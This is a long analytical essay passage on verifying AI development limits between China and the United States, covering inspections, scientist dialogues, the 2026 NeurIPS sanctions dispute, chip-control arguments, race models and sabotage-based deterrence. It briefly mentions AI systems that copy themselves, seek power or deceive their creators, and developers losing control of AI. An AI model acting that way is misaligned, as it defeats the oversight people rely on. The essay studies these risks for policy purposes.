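Many scientists would object to any government deciding what they may study. In the United States, this is also a constitutional problem. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that classifying AI research would be a prior restraint, meaning that the government stops speech before it happens. Courts presume that such restraints are unconstitutional unless the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. This might be hard to show for a paper about efficient training, because any danger would depend on what other people later built.

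The nearest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret as soon as anyone produces it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this is constitutional. In 1979, the government sued to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before it could reach the Court.

Supporters of research limits can reply that scientists have accepted secrecy when the danger seemed great enough. Mark and Scher describe how physicists, reportedly led by Leo Szilard, withheld papers in 1940 that could have helped Germany build an atomic bomb. One of the papers showed that graphite worked well in reactors. German scientists wrongly concluded that it did not and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. But the physicists who withheld their papers chose secrecy because they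 feared a particular enemy, whereas an AI agreement would impose it on many researchers who doubt that the danger is real.

Surveillance is another concern. Scher's list includes monitoring software on researchers' work computers and secure offices without personal devices. Scher warns that governments could misuse such measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. The usual reply is to choose less intrusive measures where possible. A whistleblower channel collects nothing about people who don't use it, and automated reviews can hide most of the material from human inspectors. This reply is more convincing in countries where courts and journalists can expose abuses than in China, where the government could more easily hide them.

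Researchers of Chinese heritage in the United States also have reason to fear ethnic profiling after the China Initiative. Interviewing everyone in a particular job, or choosing people at random, would reduce that risk. The estimate of 180 inspectors suggests that broad coverage is affordable. Prejudice could still affect whom inspectors choose to question again. Some Chinese researchers in California might also be afraid to talk to inspectors from China, especially if they have relatives there.

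Governments could also use inspections to spy. In January 1999, American officials acknowledged that US spies had worked on the United Nations teams inspecting Iraq's weapons. Auditors inside an AI company could learn its methods without taking any files. Baker and colleagues propose limiting inspectors to agreed questions and letting employees tell their company if an inspector asks for more. The draft agreement would also let the inspected country approve the members of surprise inspection teams.

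These safeguards would reduce spying but could not stop skilled inspectors from remembering what they saw. Training secrets would be less useful during a halt, because nobody could legally use them to build better models. They would become valuable again if the agreement collapsed, so each country would still have a reason to collect them.

### What happens when AI does the research?

Automating research would weaken checks that rely on people, because fewer people would know about a breach. In the first example, if AI agents let 20 people do the work of 200, the chance that someone would report a breach would fall from 87 to 18 percent. Barnett and Scher raise the possibility that human experts will become largely obsolete, in which case monitoring them would achieve little.

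Some people would probably still be involved. Baker and colleagues expect humans to go on running organisations and building and maintaining data centres. They also suggest requiring developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them, although someone could remove that training. Scher notes that governments could monitor AI systems much more closely than people without raising the same legal objections. But AI systems are easy to copy and harder to find than human researchers, especially if they can run on an ordinary computer.

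The value of monitoring researchers therefore depends on when an agreement begins. Scher and Thiergart estimate that whistleblower programmes and interviews could be ready in less than a year, while Scher and colleagues expect that developing secure technology for monitoring chips remotely will take two to five years. Checks on people could help in the meantime if the agreement began while research still needed many people. If it began after AI systems had taken over most of the work, inspectors would have to rely mainly on finding the chips, and Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

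## Scientific contact between China and the United States

Interviews, audits and chip counts can reassure two governments only if both accept the same technical definitions and trust the people who apply them. Chinese and American AI researchers could help with both because they read the same papers, use many of the same tests and submit work to the same conferences. Shared expertise of this kind seems to have helped nuclear arms control, even though American and Soviet scientists had far less contact than Chinese and American scientists have today.

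### How experts can help governments agree

Political scientists call a group of experts who influence policy together an epistemic community. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on the subject, defines one as a network of recognised professionals who share:

- values that give them a reason to act
- beliefs about what causes the problem
- standards for judging evidence
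- a common policy aim

Haas argues that governments turn to experts when they can't tell where a policy will lead. The experts explain how the problem works, which can change what a government thinks is in its interest. If experts in two countries give the same explanation, their governments are more likely to choose compatible policies. Their influence lasts longer when the experts get jobs in ministries and international organisations.

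Experts can also define what an agreement should measure. Suppose a treaty limits the number of operations used to train a model. Engineers usually estimate that number as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word) and D is the number of tokens in its training data. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

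6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them to process each token. A negotiator who estimated its training compute from all 671 billion would get a figure about 18 times too high. Chinese and American engineers could quickly settle a disagreement over which number to use, which might otherwise lead diplomats to suspect each other of bad faith.

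Researchers could also vouch for some of the other side's claims. If China declared how much compute it had used to train a model, American researchers could judge whether that amount could plausibly have produced a model that good. But they couldn't tell whether China had left a second training run out of its declaration.

AI researchers as a whole don't meet Haas's definition because they disagree about the danger, as their 2023 survey answers about extremely bad outcomes showed. A smaller group who work on AI safety may qualify, but governments can easily find equally distinguished researchers who disagree with them.

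The evidence for the theory is also limited. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, points out that most of the research looks narrowly at scientists and at single cases. A single case in which experts succeeded can't show how often they fail. Haas's contributors tried to deal with this by comparing countries with and without active expert groups. One of them, John Ikenberry, studied British and American plans for the economy after the Second World War. He found that experts could agree only on matters away from political conflict, but advanced AI is at the centre of the conflict between China and the United States.

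### The nuclear precedent

The most relevant success is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against ballistic missiles. American strategists had argued that such defences were dangerous, because each side would build more missiles to overwhelm the other's. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) traces how the American government based its negotiations on their theory of arms control and how the theory then spread to the Soviet Union.

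Adler describes the American experts as several factions with some common ground, and says their ideas came from one country. AI experts therefore may not need to agree on everything or form a single international community to be useful. But someone has to persuade the other side, which took years in the Soviet case. Two American scientists, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann, put the case against missile defence to Soviet colleagues in India in January 1964. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still rejected it when he met President Lyndon Johnson more than three years later. The Soviet Union was also having trouble with its own expensive system around Moscow, so persuasion was probably only part of the reason it signed the treaty.

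The meeting in India was one of the Pugwash conferences, at which scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. The first took place in 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash, with 22 participants, including the Chinese physicist Zhou Peiyuan. In 1962, American and Soviet participants suggested placing sealed, automatic earthquake detectors in each other's countries, so that a ban on underground nuclear tests would need fewer inspections. That December, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered to accept three. But the two sides still disagreed over inspections, so the 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests.

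Historians give the Pugwash conferences some credit, though less than their admirers do. The conferences shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, one of their founders. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999), which draws on Soviet sources, argues that contact with Western scientists influenced Soviet decisions on testing and missile defence. In his account, Soviet scientists could achieve a lot by reaching the top leaders but very little otherwise.

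A 1986 project is a closer model for verifying an AI agreement. An American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences for American scientists to install earthquake detectors near the main Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan. No treaty required this, and the Reagan administration opposed a complete test ban. But the project showed that the Soviet government would accept American monitoring equipment near one of its most secret sites. Chinese and American researchers could test a way of confirming the size of a training run, using chips and a model that neither country considers secret.

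Good relations between scientists aren't enough to sustain cooperation. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers* examines how networks of scientists and strategists supported nuclear cooperation between the United States and Russia in the 1990s. Many of those programmes later faltered, and people have often blamed high-level politics and changing national interests.

### How much do Chinese and American researchers work together?

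China and the United States write more AI papers together than any other two countries, but fewer than expected from their total output. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) analyzes nearly two million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021. For each year, it builds one network of countries linked by co-written papers and another of countries linked by citations.

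Raw counts of joint papers mostly reflect how much each country publishes. In 2021, France wrote 198 papers with Italy and only 52 with Tunisia, but those 52 were almost 15 percent of Tunisia's international collaborations, while the 198 were about 5 percent of Italy's. Gallo and colleagues therefore generated 500 random networks for each year. On average, these kept each country's number of partners and total number of joint papers but otherwise shuffled who worked with whom. They then scored each pair of countries:

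z = (actual joint papers − average in the random networks) / standard deviation.

Two countries that wrote 300 joint papers would score about 2.2 if the random networks gave them an average of 100, with a standard deviation of 90. Gallo and colleagues counted a tie as significant if its score averaged more than 2 between 2017 and 2021. The United States had 46 such ties and China had 17, mostly with neighbours and old partners such as Pakistan. China and the United States had no significant tie with each other. The number of papers they wrote together had increased since the 1990s, but the number expected from their output had grown faster.

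The table shows how other large producers of AI research moved between 2000 and 2021.

| Direction | Countries |
|---|---|
| Closer to the United States, further from China | Britain, Germany |
| Closer to both | France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan, Israel |
| Closer to China, no clear trend with the United States | Australia, Brazil, Russia, Spain and others |
| Closer to China, further from the United States | India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan |

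Some of these groupings depend on the method. In a simpler comparison of 2000 with 2021, for example, Australia and Spain move closer to both China and the United States. The table also shows trends rather than current levels. India, for example, moved away from the United States but still had a significant tie with it.

Gallo and colleagues suggest that countries close to both China and the United States could keep knowledge moving between the two and reduce the risk of incompatible regulations. France or Japan might be a good host for joint research. But co-authorship is a poor predictor of which side a government would take. Taiwan and South Korea, for example, have moved towards China in research but depend on the United States for their security.

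Digital Science found that China was the top collaborator of the United States, Britain and the European Union on AI research in 2024. ETO, a data project at Georgetown University, found that China and the United States were each other's main partners by a wide margin, although their joint work was growing more slowly than before. These results are consistent with the finding by Gallo and colleagues, because China publishes so much that it can be other countries' largest partner while collaborating less than expected for its size.

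The collaboration data in the network study stop in 2021, before the United States imposed broad controls on AI chips. More recent accounts are more pessimistic. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications and found that the partnership in AI peaked in 2019. Zhang also found that joint publications had become a smaller share of the total, which can happen while their number is still rising. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China that colleagues worry even about giving a talk at a Chinese university.

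### Unofficial dialogues on AI safety

Scientists have set up a separate channel, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), where senior researchers from China and Western countries discuss the most serious risks. Participants include Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, who have all won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists meetings in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025.

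The statements became more specific between Beijing and Venice. In Beijing, the scientists proposed "red lines" against AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power or deceive their creators. In Venice, they asked governments to prepare for emergencies and support independent research on verification, according to the summary of IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* outlines a possible arrangement in which developers would have to show their own country's authorities that a system would not cross the red lines. An international body could help enforce common standards, for example by making market access depend on compliance.

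It is hard to trace any government decision to these statements. The Venice statement called for more AI safety institutes, and five months later a group of Chinese institutions, including Tsinghua, launched an association as China's counterpart to the institutes abroad. But Britain and the United States had announced their institutes in 2023, so China already had a reason to create a counterpart.

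Some participants have access to leaders. Yao, who left Princeton for Tsinghua in 2004, received a public letter of praise from Xi Jinping in 2024, and Bengio chairs an international scientific report on AI safety that governments commissioned. Evangelista found that Soviet scientists needed this kind of access. However, nobody outside the two governments knows how either one uses the participants' advice.

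The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) has the more modest aim of listing research problems in three areas: building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and controlling them after release. It also argues that competitors can share some safety work without giving up an advantage, as rival aircraft makers do. The paper came out of an April 2025 meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries, including researchers from Tsinghua and leading American AI companies.

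The Singapore Consensus doesn't ask anyone to stop developing AI, which made it easier to support than a treaty. Its agenda could still help an agreement, because verifying one would require technical methods that don't yet exist. The number of joint projects that follow will be a better measure of its value than the number of supporters.

### The NeurIPS sanctions dispute

In March 2026, a legal mistake showed how easily scientific contact can break down. The NeurIPS Foundation, which runs the conference, is a non-profit in California and must obey American sanctions. It wrote in its handbook, published on 23 March, that the law forbade it to provide services such as peer review to "individuals representing sanctioned institutions" and that it could not accept their papers. The foundation has since changed the wording, but *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026) reproduces the original.

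The NeurIPS handbook linked to a US Treasury search tool that covers several lists with different legal effects. Americans can't do business with anyone on the Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list. Another list names companies that the United States links to China's military, including Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, but only stops Americans from trading their securities. By linking to the whole tool, NeurIPS seemed to bar researchers at companies on either list. Baptista reported for Reuters that earlier NeurIPS rules had covered only the SDN list.

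Some early reports confused the two lists. *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026) and a summary published with Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) both said the new rule applied to the SDN list. But that was the narrower list, which NeurIPS soon returned to.

The China Computer Federation, a professional society, responded on 25 March by urging Chinese researchers not to submit papers to NeurIPS or do any academic work for it. It also threatened to drop the conference from its list of recommended venues. The much larger China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) condemned the rule the next day. On 27 March, CAST stopped accepting applications for funding to attend and announced that papers from that year's conference would not count in applications for its projects, according to Guangming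 Daily, a Chinese newspaper.

NeurIPS reversed the rule later on 27 March and apologised. It blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers and denied ever meaning to go beyond its legal obligations (*The Fortieth Annual Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems*, 2026). The corrected rule, in NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, bars only people and organisations on the SDN list and anyone NeurIPS "reasonably believes represents or is affiliated with" them.

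Chinese pressure probably sped up the reversal, but researchers elsewhere had objected too. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, refused to review papers, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*. NeurIPS had posted a first, vague response on 26 March, before CAST cut off funding.

The apology didn't end the dispute. The Wire China reported in April that CAST had kept its measures and that Chinese scientific bodies were discussing how to make domestic AI conferences more competitive. A Chinese scientist who had held a senior reviewing role at NeurIPS said that many colleagues had decided not to submit papers because they feared it would look "politically incorrect" and harm their careers. If enough of them didn't submit, counts based on NeurIPS 2026, which opens on 6 December, will understate how many leading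 researchers work in China.

The same thing could happen again. In 2019, the engineering society IEEE stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers, and the US Commerce Department resolved this by clarifying that its export rules did not cover peer review. The Treasury had issued no similar clarification about NeurIPS when *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* appeared, so the corrected rule depended on the foundation's own reading of the law. An AI agreement could remove much of this risk by explicitly permitting peer review and joint safety research.

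### Doubts about scientific contact

Scientists don't make foreign policy, and Haas accepts that international power strongly limits how far governments follow experts. The nuclear cases suggest that scientists can prepare ideas for leaders who want an agreement but can't make leaders want one. This kind of preparation may already have happened on a small scale with AI. Scholars and former officials from Brookings and Tsinghua had been discussing military AI since 2019, five years before Biden and Xi affirmed human control over nuclear weapons. But the United States had already made that commitment publicly in 2022, so it is unclear what the talks added.

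Chinese participants may also be unable to speak freely. Those who need official approval to travel have a strong reason to avoid offending the government, and the reaction to NeurIPS shows that even submitting a paper can feel risky. Soviet scientists at Pugwash faced tighter controls, yet they still carried ideas back to Moscow. A dialogue can therefore pass messages between governments even when some participants are cautious, but it reveals less about what they privately believe. Public criticism of a Chinese company's safety practices would be stronger evidence of a scientist's independence than signing a statement on keeping AI under human control, which Xi also calls for.

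Close scientific ties have often existed alongside rivalry. German and British scientists worked together closely before 1914, but after war began, Max Planck and other leading German scientists signed a manifesto defending their country's conduct. Chinese and American researchers wrote more AI papers together even as their governments became more hostile. More co-authorship is therefore unlikely to produce a treaty by itself, and the Americans and Soviets reached major arms agreements with far less joint research. Regular contact between a few people who understand verification and can reach their leaders would probably help more than additional joint papers.

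The most serious objection to scientific contact is that it can make a rival's AI more capable. *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (AlShebli, Memon and colleagues) found that joint papers had more impact than work by either country without the other. That is good for science, but cooperation may also speed up the development an agreement is meant to slow. Safety research carries some of the same risk, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product.

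Both countries benefit from scientific contact. Delip Rao of the University of Pennsylvania told The Wire China that work by DeepSeek and Alibaba had changed how others in the industry build AI. If joint projects ended, researchers in each country could still read the other's published papers, but they would have fewer chances to learn by working side by side. Joint research on verification probably carries the least risk, because a better way to measure a training run does little to improve the model. Testing on real systems could still expose a company's methods or security weaknesses, so joint projects should start with older chips and models that are already public.

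## Whether evenly spread talent favours racing or restraint

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, both think highly of China's AI researchers, but Huang wants to sell them American chips and Amodei wants to keep the chips from them. Others cite the same talent to argue for an all-out race or for a treaty. Each of these four arguments also depends on assumptions about chips, danger and trust.

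### Racing to stay ahead

Racing has official support in Washington. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability", meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The Trump administration gave its 2025 plan for AI the title *Winning the Race*. The argument runs:

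1. China has the researchers to build advanced AI, so it will do so whatever the United States does.
2. The first country to build it will gain a large and lasting advantage.
3. The United States can get there first and control what it builds.
4. So the United States should race.

The first premise is plausible but unproven, since Chinese companies have mostly followed close behind American ones. The third premise is weaker. Barnett and Scher list seven things that an American national project would have to get right, including keeping its lead, avoiding war, keeping control of the AI and preventing abuses of power at home. If each independently had an 80 percent chance of going well, the chance of all seven going well would be only about 21 percent (0.8^7).

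The spread of talent makes such a project harder. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang point out in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that many of the project's researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. They also expect China to find the site by satellite and sabotage it before the United States could win. In *The Manhattan Trap*, cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Katzke and Futerman similarly argue that if the winner would gain overwhelming power, the loser has a strong reason to stop the project by force.

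Supporters of racing can reply that if the United States held back and China did not, the danger would remain and China would make the important decisions about safety. This is a strong argument against a pause by one country, but a much weaker one against an agreement that China joined.

### Denying chips

Amodei made the case for chip controls in January 2025, a few days after DeepSeek's R1 had led many people to conclude that the controls had failed. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei called DeepSeek's staff "simply very talented engineers" and treated their skill as a reason to tighten the controls. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) develops the argument:

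1. Chinese companies have world-class researchers, and nobody can take away what they know.
2. Those researchers still need advanced chips, which the United States and its allies control.
3. A long American lead would be safer than a close race.
4. So the United States should deny China the chips.

The second premise depends on enforcement, which has been patchy. Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. Chinese companies have also rented banned chips in Southeast Asia, which was legal because the rules covered sales but not remote use.

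Smuggling on this scale is consistent with Amodei's expectation that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. American policy has been a bigger problem for the strategy. In December 2025 Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the US government, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

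Anthropic thinks that stricter controls and a crackdown on distillation could give the United States a lead over China of 12 to 24 months, while most recent estimates suggest four to nine. It argues that in a close race, companies would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate. It also says that safety talks with China would go best if the United States had a large lead. Such a lead may make China more willing to talk, but a country that is far ahead also has less reason to offer anything in return.

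Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes the argument's timing in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. In his essay, Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and Anthropic, in a later paper, expects "transformative" AI by 2028. Ding argues that if AI takes ten years or more to change the balance of power, the controls will give China both time and a reason to build its own chip industry.

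AI's rapid progress in 2026 makes a long wait for very capable models less likely. But Ding's historical evidence is about how slowly countries put new technologies to use. Electricity took decades to transform armies, mainly through communications and transport, and AI could face a similar delay even if the models improve quickly.

### Selling chips and talking

Huang's case starts from the claim that half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese, which he has made in several versions:

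- In May 2025 he said that half of them "are Chinese", in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls* (2025).
- In October 2025 he said that about half were in China, according to Fortune (2025).
- Later that month he said that half came from China, as Chon (2025) reports in *Nvidia’s Huang defends China tech talent at DC conference*.
- In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that China had half of the researchers, and later that half of AI developers were there.

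Nationality, origin and location are different things, and developers are a much larger group than researchers. Judged by the NeurIPS counts for 2025, "come from China" is about right or slightly low, but "in China" is too high, because only about 40 percent of authors worked there. Still, Huang's argument would work almost as well with the lower figure:

1. China has so many good researchers that it will advance whatever the United States does.
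2. If they build on American chips, the United States gains money and influence. If they can't, they will build on Huawei's chips and spread that technology around the world.
3. Treating China as an enemy makes it harder to agree on how people should use AI.
4. So the United States should sell China chips and encourage the two countries' researchers to talk.

Huang has a commercial interest in this conclusion. He told Stratechery that one round of restrictions had forced Nvidia to write off $5.5 billion and give up $15 billion in sales, and that the Chinese market was worth about $50 billion a year. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, writes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* that Huang is "doubtless talking his agenda and book". Anthropic has an interest too, because it competes with Chinese developers. Huang complained to Patel that the controls were "all for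 the benefit of one company". These interests are reasons to check both companies' premises, but they don't make either company's argument wrong.

The first premise is the weakest, at least if it means that selling chips would make little difference. Patel asked how Nvidia's chips could be much better than Huawei's if China would do the same things without them. Huang answered that people settle for the only option they have. But if Nvidia's chips are better, selling them speeds up Chinese AI.

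Patel also argued that China's good researchers make it more dangerous to sell China the chips, because computing power makes researchers productive. The economists' formula for research output supports this. If people and compute have equal weight, a country with four times as many researchers gains twice as much from the same increase in compute. Huang's premise about talent can therefore support Amodei's conclusion.

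Huang has a better case on the long-term drawbacks of the controls. They gave Chinese companies a strong reason to buy from Huawei, and Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95 percent to zero, according to Fortune. Anthropic replies that China had begun investing heavily in chips years before the controls. Selling more chips would also probably not keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia. Patel pointed out that China bought many iPhones and Teslas and still developed strong rivals to both.

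### Agreeing on limits

People who want limits on AI can accept Huang's view of Chinese researchers and Amodei's fear of a close race. They conclude that both countries should stop competing over the most dangerous systems:

1. Both countries have the researchers to build advanced AI, so neither can expect a lasting lead.
2. A race makes a disaster more likely, and a disaster would harm both.
3. Each country can check the other's compliance well enough.
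4. So both should agree on limits.

Barnett and Scher hold the strictest version of this position. They want governments to prepare for a halt, and write that humanity "should be able to stop AI development in a coordinated fashion". Their case depends mostly on the second premise, because even a permanent lead would not protect anyone if the winner lost control of its AI.

Someone less worried about losing control has to rely more on the first premise. That premise is doubtful because talent is spread much more evenly than chips, and chips will matter more if AI systems take over research.

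Hendrycks and colleagues reject the third premise. They argue that armed forces want the abilities a pause would forbid, such as hacking, and that a treaty without verification would be "toothless". Proposals for inspections have become much more detailed since they wrote in 2025, but a small secret project would still be hard to find.

### What Chinese officials and experts say

China's government opposes chip controls and supports international cooperation on AI, but it has not called for a halt. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says AI should always remain under human control and supports discussing a new international body through the United Nations. It also opposes "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI". In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation. Speaking in Shanghai, he listed chip shortages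 and restrictions on the exchange of talent among the obstacles to progress.

This position is closest to Huang's, with more emphasis on shared rules. It also suits a country that is behind in chips, because cooperation on China's terms would give it better access to technology. China's government has invested tens of billions of dollars in AI and semiconductors and is pressing businesses and public services to adopt AI quickly. It could be sincere about cooperation, but accepting foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres would be much stronger evidence of that than its statements are.

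Some Chinese experts, including Andrew Yao, have gone further than their government by backing red lines for AI. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua, said in Paris in February 2025 that worsening US-China relations were hurting efforts to manage AI's risks.

Chinese companies are more concerned about chips. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who said that supplying American chips would have a "huge, really huge" impact. Anthropic chose this quotation to show that export controls work, and an executive who wants chips has a reason to emphasise the need for them. But many Chinese executives have made similar complaints, and these complaints fit the evidence on China's shortage of computing power.

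### A two-country game

A simple game shows how the balance between two countries affects their choices. The winner of a race to build powerful AI gets 10 points and the loser gets 0. If both race, there is also a 20 percent chance of a disaster that costs each of them 20 points, which is an expected loss of 4. If both hold back, each gets 4. A country with probability p of winning therefore expects this from a race:

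10p − 4.

A country with a 90 percent chance of winning expects 5 points from racing, so it refuses an agreement worth 4. Its rival expects −3 and would sign. If each has a 50 percent chance, each expects 1 point from racing, and both prefer the agreement. A country prefers racing when its chance of winning is above 80 percent.

Preferring an agreement is different from keeping it. Suppose one country races while the other holds back. The racer is certain to win, and the risk of disaster is only 10 percent because nobody is hurrying it. It expects 10 − 2 = 8 points and the other expects −2. With evenly matched countries, the outcomes are as follows, with country A's points first:

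| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | −2, 8 |
| A races | 8, −2 | 1, 1 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 8 points by racing and 4 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 point by racing and −2 by holding back. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 point each, when they could have had 4 each by both holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Being evenly matched makes both countries want an agreement, but each is still tempted to cheat.

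A large gap leads the weaker country to hold back. With a 10 percent chance of winning, it expects −3 points from racing and −2 from holding back. The risk of disaster then falls from 20 to 10 percent, although the weaker country still suffers if the winner causes a disaster. Without an agreement, both countries race only when each has between a 20 and 80 percent chance of winning, which is also the range in which both would prefer an agreement.

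Inspections can remove the temptation to cheat. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability q, and the other country then joins the race with an even chance of winning. The cheat expects

8(1 − q) + 1q = 8 − 7q.

On average, cheating earns less than the 4 points for complying if q, the chance that inspectors catch the cheat, is above 4/7, or about 57 percent. But a cheat caught late may keep a head start. If that gives it a 70 percent chance of winning after being caught, it would get 3 points instead of 1, and inspectors would need to catch more than 80 percent of cheats to make complying the better choice.

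### Why a close race can be more dangerous

The countries in this game choose only whether to race. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, let competitors choose how careful to be as well. Their model gives each team three numbers:

- Capability, or skill at building AI, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum called μ.
- Safety, which the team chooses, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.
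- Enmity, from 0 if the team doesn't care who wins to 1 if a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 1 minus its enmity if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster.

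Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a gap Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then roughly what it expects to score by winning. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e), where e is its enmity. Overtaking is worthwhile only if

s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ/e.

In this model, the leader can choose a safety level of up to Δ/e, capped at 1, without inviting a challenge, where Δ is the gap between the leader and its rival and e is their enmity. With the highest enmity, a gap of 0.8 leads to a 20 percent chance of disaster, and a gap of 0.2 leads to an 80 percent chance. If enmity falls to 0.25, the smaller gap is as safe as the larger one was. Evenly matched rivals are dangerous only if they care a great deal about who wins, because only then does a small gap prevent the leader from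 being careful.

The chance of disaster also depends on what the teams know. The table gives the average chance for two teams with the highest enmity, calculated with the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues. When μ is 1, the largest possible difference in skill is worth as much in the race as dropping every precaution.

| Largest possible difference in skill (μ) | Teams know nobody's skill | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
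|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The risk falls as differences in skill become more important, because teams gain relatively less by skipping precautions. It is lowest when nobody knows how capable any team is. This complicates arms control, because inspectors need information about each country's progress. Countries that shared this information without agreeing on limits could make their race more dangerous.

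Ding cites this model to question whether a large American lead would be safer. But the passage quoted in ChinAI is about the number of teams, not the size of the lead, and it applies only when each team knows its own skill but not the others'. The effect can also be small. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 4, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent. When teams know each other's skill, the model supports Anthropic's worry about a close race.

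Under the model, a better objection to chip controls is that they may increase enmity as well as the gap. If they widen the gap from 0.2 to 0.3 but raise enmity from 0.5 to 0.9, the leader's safety falls from 0.40 to 0.33, making a disaster more likely.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that there is only one winner, every precaution slows a team down, and no government regulates the race. Teams also can't improve their capability by hiring researchers or buying chips. They all have the same enmity, and each makes the best choice for itself. In practice, customers may prefer safer products, which would give companies a reason to be careful even in a close race. The model can explain why a narrow gap might be dangerous, but its percentages are not forecasts.

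### Deterrence by sabotage

Nuclear weapons also gave two rivals a reason to act first, yet neither attacked. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why the same logic might fail for AI. In its simple version of nuclear deterrence, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is bigger than

V = (I + (1 − π)D)/π,

where I is the cost of acting, π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons, and D is the damage from retaliation. If I is 1, π is 0.5 and D is 10, the prize must be worth more than 12. If D rises to 100, the prize must be worth more than 102. A more destructive war therefore makes both sides more cautious.

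A country that loses the race to advanced AI may have no way to retaliate, and it will also suffer if the winner loses control of its AI. Waiting therefore offers little protection, and greater danger doesn't necessarily make countries more cautious.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose to restore deterrence by threatening to stop a project before it succeeds. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to dominate the others with AI, its rivals would first spy on the project, then secretly damage its training runs, then hack its data centres and, as a last resort, fire missiles at them. This threat would deter each country from trying. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat already exists and that governments should make it more stable by explaining how they would respond and building data centres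 far from cities.

Widely spread talent helps make the threat credible, because it makes secrecy harder to sustain. Hendrycks and colleagues say that Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies. They argue that trying to keep every secret from a rival superpower would mean removing many of these people, which would send talent abroad and weaken the companies.

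*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that deterrence through MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and that someone may always fail to understand the threat. It adds that rivals under MAIM might build AI systems to favour their own country and police others, which could make the systems more dangerous. But it accepts that racing also increases the risk of war, so the danger of escalation under MAIM isn't a reason to prefer a race.

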